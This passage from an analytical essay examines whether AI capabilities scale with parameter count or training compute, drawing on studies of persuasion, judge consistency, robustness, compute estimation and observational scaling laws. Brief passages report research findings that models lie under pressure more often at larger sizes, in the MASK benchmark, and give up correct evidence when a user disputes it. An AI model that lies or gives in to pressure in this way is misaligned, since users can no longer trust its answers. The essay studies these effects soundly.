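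Differences in post-training may be one reason the line is flatter. If their effects were unrelated to compute, they would scatter the points around the line without flattening it on average. They flatten it when a model with less compute happens to get post-training that makes it more persuasive, as the March version of GPT-4o seems to have. A rough refit that counts all the developer-trained results equally, with a separate intercept for each experiment, gives a slope of about 0.5. Leaving out that version of GPT-4o raises the slope to about 0.85.

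Errors in the compute estimates could also flatten the line. The figure for GPT-4.5, for example, relies on a suggestion by industry insiders that OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for it as for GPT-4. Even for the open model Qwen1.5-110B, the study's table lists 4 trillion training tokens but gives a compute figure that corresponds to 3 trillion.

Still, errors in the estimated compute ratios would have to be very large to explain the weak slope on their own. The estimated distances between models on the logarithmic scale would have to be 5.7 times too long. GPT-4.5 would then have had only about 1.35 times as much compute as GPT-4o, not the estimated 5.5 times. Smaller errors could account for part of the difference.

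The developer-trained models also covered a narrower range of compute, 360-fold compared with about 5,000-fold for the models with identical post-training. A narrow range makes a slope less certain but does not in itself make it flatter. The interval for the developer-trained models is wide enough to just include 1.83. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two slopes directly, the difference was −1.39 points, with an interval from −2.72 to −0.11. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the interval only narrowly excludes zero.

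The developer-trained models are also all towards the upper end of the compute scale, where persuasiveness may be levelling off. The models with identical post-training show slight signs of this. The 405-billion-parameter Llama had nearly six times as much compute as the 70-billion-parameter one but was only 0.75 points more persuasive, or about 1 point per tenfold increase in compute. That estimate is very uncertain because it comes from just two models.

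The design cannot separate these explanations. The developer-trained models differ in post-training, the training compute of most is only estimated, and none was trained with a small amount of compute. A decisive test would apply the same post-training to the base versions of GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and the smaller models in their families, but only the developers have access to those versions.

The researchers conclude that near-term gains in persuasiveness are more likely to come from post-training and prompting than from scale. The reward-model results and the two versions of Qwen1.5-72B support the idea that post-training can outweigh a large difference in scale. The flat slope is weak evidence for this because it could have several other causes.

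### Open families as a control

*JudgeSense* includes open-weight Qwen3 models whose sizes are known to be 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often each model gave the same verdict under two wordings, then subtracted how often it agreed with itself when shown the same wording twice. A negative result means that rewording caused extra disagreement. They did not interpret results where a model agreed with itself less than 90% of the time, because rewording can do little to make such a model less consistent.

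| Task | Effect of rewording, in points (8B, 14B, 32B) | Agreement between wordings (8B, 14B, 32B) |
|---|---|---|
| Is a statement true? | −6.0, −4.2, −4.4 | 85%, 89%, 95% |
| Which passage is more relevant? | −3.2, −0.4, −3.6 | 87%, 93%, 95% |
| Which response is better? | not interpreted, −5.0, −2.7 | 77%, 87%, 95% |
| How coherent is a summary? | not interpreted, not interpreted, −27.2 | 56%, 58%, 70% |

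The middle column shows no consistent trend, and the researchers conclude that parameter count did not predict stability within the family. That conclusion fits the measure they chose, which is the extra disagreement caused by rewording. But agreement between wordings, before the subtraction, rises with size at every step in all four tasks, so the larger models were more consistent overall.

Neither column isolates the effect of size. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models were distilled partly from the 32-billion-parameter model they are compared with. The estimates are also imprecise. On the true-or-false task, for example, the 95% intervals for all three models overlap, so a modest trend could have gone unnoticed.

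In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) gave 19 open models evidence about climate science and then had a user dispute the correct answer. The results were similarly uneven. In some families, certain small or medium-sized models gave in more easily than both smaller and larger ones. Training also mattered. Qwen models that had learned reasoning by distillation from DeepSeek-R1 spread their probabilities more widely across the possible answers than ordinary Qwen models of the same size.

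Even identical post-training does not make a family fully comparable. The Qwen1.5 models in the persuasion study had different amounts of training text:

| Qwen1.5 models | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters | 2.4 trillion |
| 7, 14 and 32 billion | 4 trillion |
| 72 billion | 3 trillion |

Below 32 billion parameters, the larger models were also trained on more text, which makes the effect of size look too strong. The 72-billion-parameter model was trained on less text than the 32-billion-parameter one, so comparing those two understates the effect of size. The 72-billion-parameter model was less persuasive, at 6.3 points against 7.4, although a difference that small could be due to chance. Plotting persuasiveness against training compute accounts for the amount of text but not its quality.

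### What would a clean test look like?

A clean test would compare models of several sizes that had the same training text, training method, post-training and test settings. Repeating the training with different random starting points would show how much of the variation in results is due to chance.

Models in the Pythia family differ in little besides size. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) uses the family because its training was public and consistent. Its ten models have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same public dataset of about 300 billion tokens. The researchers trained each model further on the same 20,000 examples per task, with at least three random seeds, and tested how well it resisted inputs designed to mislead it. Larger models were often more robust, but not on every task. Because the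 data and method were the same for all the models, differences in the training recipe cannot explain why the results varied by task.

Howe and colleagues ran similar tests on Qwen2.5, a newer family with less transparent training, and found that size made less difference. They attribute this partly to a narrower range of sizes, but also suspect that the smaller models benefited from training text generated by larger ones. Such indirect distillation would affect even the versions without post-training.

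A controlled suite tests a narrower effect than a comparison of commercial tiers. Every Pythia model was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 21,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and only 25 for the largest. Pythia therefore shows what happens when a developer adds parameters without adding text. A company building a larger commercial model might well add both.

The Pythia suite also stops at 12 billion parameters and performs worse overall than modern models. An ability that improves steadily across Pythia may have levelled off in much larger models, or may depend on post-training that Pythia never had. The results therefore cannot show how much of Claude Opus's lead over Haiku comes from size. To measure that, Anthropic would have to train models of both sizes in the same way.

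## Can training compute or a general ability score replace parameter count?

Besides price, the main substitutes for parameter count on the horizontal axis are training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and a general ability score calculated from many benchmarks. Developers of closed models seldom publish training compute, so outsiders usually have to estimate it too. An ability score requires only test results, but it doesn't measure scale.

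### From size to compute

The standard approximation for a language model's training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the parameter count and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, N should be the active count, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models.

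Taking logarithms gives

log C = log 6 + log N + log D

An error in the assumed size therefore carries over in full to the compute estimate, where it is multiplied by any error in the token count. If the size is three times too large and the token count is twice too large, the compute estimate is six times too large. Independent threefold uncertainty bands for size and token count combine into a band of about 4.7-fold for compute.

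The slope also becomes the gain per tenfold increase in compute instead of parameters. If every tier was trained on the same text, ten times the parameters means ten times the compute, and the slope stays the same. If the developer increases text in proportion to size, ten times the parameters means a hundred times the compute, so a gain of 10 points per tenfold increase in size becomes 5 points per tenfold increase in compute.

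### How Epoch AI estimates compute for closed models

One method avoids the parameter count altogether:

compute = chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, typically 30 to 50% in large training runs. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, Epoch AI multiplies 2,500 chip-days by 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 operations. Errors in the model's assumed size cannot affect this figure. But outsiders rarely know which chips a company used or for how long, and the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 relies on second-hand reports.

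Epoch AI grades its training-compute estimates as confident, likely or speculative, with 90% ranges of 3-fold, 10-fold and 31-fold in either direction. Its example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4, whose true figure could be anywhere from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If a family's tiers span a hundredfold range of compute, independent random errors as large as the speculative grade allows would flatten the fitted slope by about 55% in a large sample.

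When hardware details are also missing, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known, and reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this on models of known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, whose scores may relate differently to training compute.

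Using training compute estimated from benchmark scores is circular in a study of scaling, as is using sizes inferred from factual recall. For example, a distilled small tier has high scores, so its training compute would be overestimated. Epoch AI warns that such estimates "should be excluded from analyses of the relationship between benchmarks and compute", and its database has a field for filtering them out. They include its figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best-known closed models. Hackenburg and colleagues used Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o in their study of persuasive conversations. Their result is not strictly circular, because persuasiveness is not one of the benchmarks, but GPT-4o's place on their compute axis reflects its general ability.

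### Three figures for GPT-4.5

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked how much of the progress in language models comes from compute. They collected MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models and calculated compute as 6ND. For 16 models they took the sizes and token counts from Alan Thompson's table of estimates. (The study's Neil Thompson is a different person.)

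They converted each score p, adjusted for guessing, to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper limit. They then fitted

log-odds = constant + 0.79 log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect captures a company's own methods. Mertens and colleagues calculated that compute alone more than accounts for the improvement from Llama 2 70B, the best model of the earliest period, to GPT-4.5, the best of the latest.

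That result depends heavily on one guess. The study puts GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 operations, about 60 times the figure in Epoch AI's list of large models. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models. With the slope held at 0.79, compute would explain these shares of the rise:

| Source of the GPT-4.5 figure | Training compute | Share of the improvement due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 6.4 × 10^25 | 59% |
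| Hackenburg and colleagues | 2.1 × 10^26 | 75% |
| Mertens and colleagues | 4.0 × 10^27 | 115% |

A share above 100% means that other factors, on balance, held GPT-4.5 back. With Epoch AI's figure, GPT-4.5 would seem to have benefited from better methods as well as greater scale.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose sizes were guessed and found that compute was still the largest contributor at the frontier. DeepSeek V3 then becomes the best recent model, and compute accounts for 1.5 of a rise of about 1.8 in log-odds. But the study's compute figure for DeepSeek V3, 10^25.8 operations, matches the result from the model's total parameter count, and the formula should use the active count. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6.0 × 10^25 operations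 with the total count and 3.3 × 10^24 with the active count. With the active count, compute would explain only about a quarter of the rise at the same slope.

The shape of the curve is uncertain too. Among 122 models from major developers, the slope was 1.10 for the half with less compute and 0.47 for the half with more. Every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI is in the second half. The lower slope may reflect diminishing returns to compute, but overestimating the compute of the largest closed models would also produce it.

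Compute is also an unreliable guide to ability among models from a single developer. After controlling for compute, release period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of that spread must come from errors in the compute figures, because the regression's residual includes them.

### Productivity and honesty

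*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with either one of 13 models or no AI help. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute was associated with about 6% less time per task, but the p-value was 0.31, so the data are compatible with no effect. Models released a year later reduced the time by about 8%, which was statistically significant.

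Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and the rest to better algorithms. Judging from the p-value, however, the 95% interval for the compute share would include both 0% and 100%. The regression also left out release date, so its compute slope includes some of the gain from better algorithms in newer models, which overstates the compute share. Random errors in the compute estimates would have the opposite effect, because they would flatten the slope and so increase the remainder attributed to algorithms.

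*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses ranks instead. It asks models factual questions neutrally and then under pressure to lie, and counts a lie when a model contradicts its neutral answer. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with factual accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Ranks don't remove circularity, so anyone using Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet should be more cautious about the correlation with accuracy than the one with honesty.

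The open-weight Qwen2.5 models in *The MASK Benchmark* provide a check that needs no estimates. The share of lies rises from 15% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 49% for the 72-billion-parameter model, with a single reversal among the seven sizes. This supports the negative trend, but part of the trend arises because the benchmark counts a model as lying only if it has a consistent belief, and small models are less consistent. The correlation with compute across all models weakened when the researchers left out cases without a consistent belief, and it disappeared on a stricter measure that ran each prompt ten times.

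### More ability from less compute

Even exact training compute figures would not rank models by ability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many tasks, including coding. Its explanation is that new post-training methods for reasoning could cut the compute needed for the main training stage roughly tenfold with no loss of performance.

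Training compute is also hard to define. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated training text for it. In a family whose smaller models are distilled from larger ones, including that compute could make the smallest model's total exceed the largest's.

A hardware-based estimate of training compute can support the claim that a family's scores rise with compute, but it cannot show whether extra parameters, extra text or longer post-training produced the rise. A benchmark-based estimate cannot establish even that scores rise with compute, because the estimate is itself partly derived from the scores.

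### Observational scaling laws

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed a way to study scaling across many model families at once without training new models. They collected scores on eight common benchmarks for 77 open base models from 21 families, then applied principal component analysis, which Nikolić also used on memorised texts. One component, or combination of the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. The first is close to a general average, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third emphasises mainly programming.

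These components take the place of scale. If S is a model's list of component scores, the law has two parts:

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

Y = h / (1 + e^−(β·S + α))

The first equation relates family f's training compute C to its ability. ν_f sets the family's starting level, and θ_f is the ability it gains from each tenfold increase in compute. The second equation predicts the score Y on some other task. The weights β set how much each component of ability matters for that task, α shifts the curve, and h is its ceiling, usually 1. Only the first equation has parameters that differ between families.

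Suppose, for simplicity, that ability has one component and that two families both gain one unit of it per tenfold increase in compute, but one family scores half a unit higher at the same compute. A model from that family then matches a model from the other family that was trained with 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as much compute. Ruan and colleagues found that, within individual families, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, which explained over 90% of the component's variation.

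They express ability in familiar units by asking how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model:

log C_equivalent = (β·S + α − b)/w

Here w and b are the slope and intercept of the line that links β·S + α to log compute among the Llama 2 models. Epoch AI's benchmark method works backward to compute in much the same way, but Ruan and colleagues treat the result as a measure of ability, not as an estimate of how much compute the developer used.

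### What the laws predicted

Ruan and colleagues fitted most of their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then tested the curves on 30 models trained with more. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, abilities that earlier researchers had thought appeared suddenly and unpredictably. The component scores predicted the 30 models' results much more accurately than raw compute did. They also predicted how much writing out their reasoning would improve models' results on school mathematics problems.

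The team published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well for the abilities that supposedly appear suddenly. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing models, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit the new ones.

There is less evidence for closed models. Ruan and colleagues used the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. They needed only GPT-4's scores on ordinary benchmarks, not its training compute. But they held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for testing on one agent benchmark, and only GPT-4 on the other.

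These successes also don't show how a closed family scales. Suppose its three tiers have ability scores of 1, 2 and 3. The first equation fits these scores perfectly with θ_f equal to 1 if the tiers' compute was 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26, and equally well with θ_f equal to 2 if it was 10^24, 10^24.5 and 10^25. The second equation predicts the same scores on the new task in both cases, because it doesn't use compute.

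### Later versions and criticisms

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) models the differences between families more fully than earlier work. It links benchmark scores to a small number of hidden skills, lets families differ in how strongly those skills respond to size and training data, and allows for correct answers by guessing. The method suits open families with published sizes and token counts, but for a closed family the researcher would have to estimate both.

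Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main component in observational scaling laws is largely a proxy for model size. Principal component analysis fits components to all the variation in the scores, including measurement error, so a component can reflect quirks of particular benchmarks rather than abilities. The thesis proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size influences its abilities, which in turn influence its scores with some error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, the proposed model predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than the observational approach did.

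If Kearns is right, a skill may correlate highly with the general component because both increase with size. The component still isn't a safe measure of size in a closed family, because training can differ between tiers. The proposed alternative separates size from ability by using known sizes, which closed families lack.

Another approach is to compare models by general ability instead of scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many benchmarks into one ability scale, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The method doesn't assume any relationship between training compute and performance. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, its index keeps each model's highest score across reasoning settings and providers. Plotting low-effort results for every tier against this index would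 therefore compare performance at one setting with ability at another.

Developers report different benchmarks for different models, and the resulting gaps are a problem because the original observational method needs a nearly complete table of scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) introduces BenchPress, which predicts a model's missing score from whatever other scores it has. The paper recommends observational scaling laws for a different task, predicting the performance of a model stronger than any in the data.

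### What an ability score can show

A researcher could study planning in a closed family without parameter counts by fitting a curve of planning score against general ability in open models, then seeing where the closed tiers fall. If they lie near the curve, their planning is about as good as their other scores suggest. A tier well above the curve may have had special training in planning.

The ability score must leave out tests of the skill under study, or it will predict that skill partly from measurements of the same skill. Ruan and colleagues therefore removed a mathematics benchmark from their components before predicting arithmetic and mathematics results.

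A rising curve shows that models with more general ability also plan better, but it does not show that larger models plan better or that making a model larger would improve its planning. For example, the Qwen3-4B model that the Qwen team re-released with new post-training would move to the right on an ability axis, even though its parameter count did not change.
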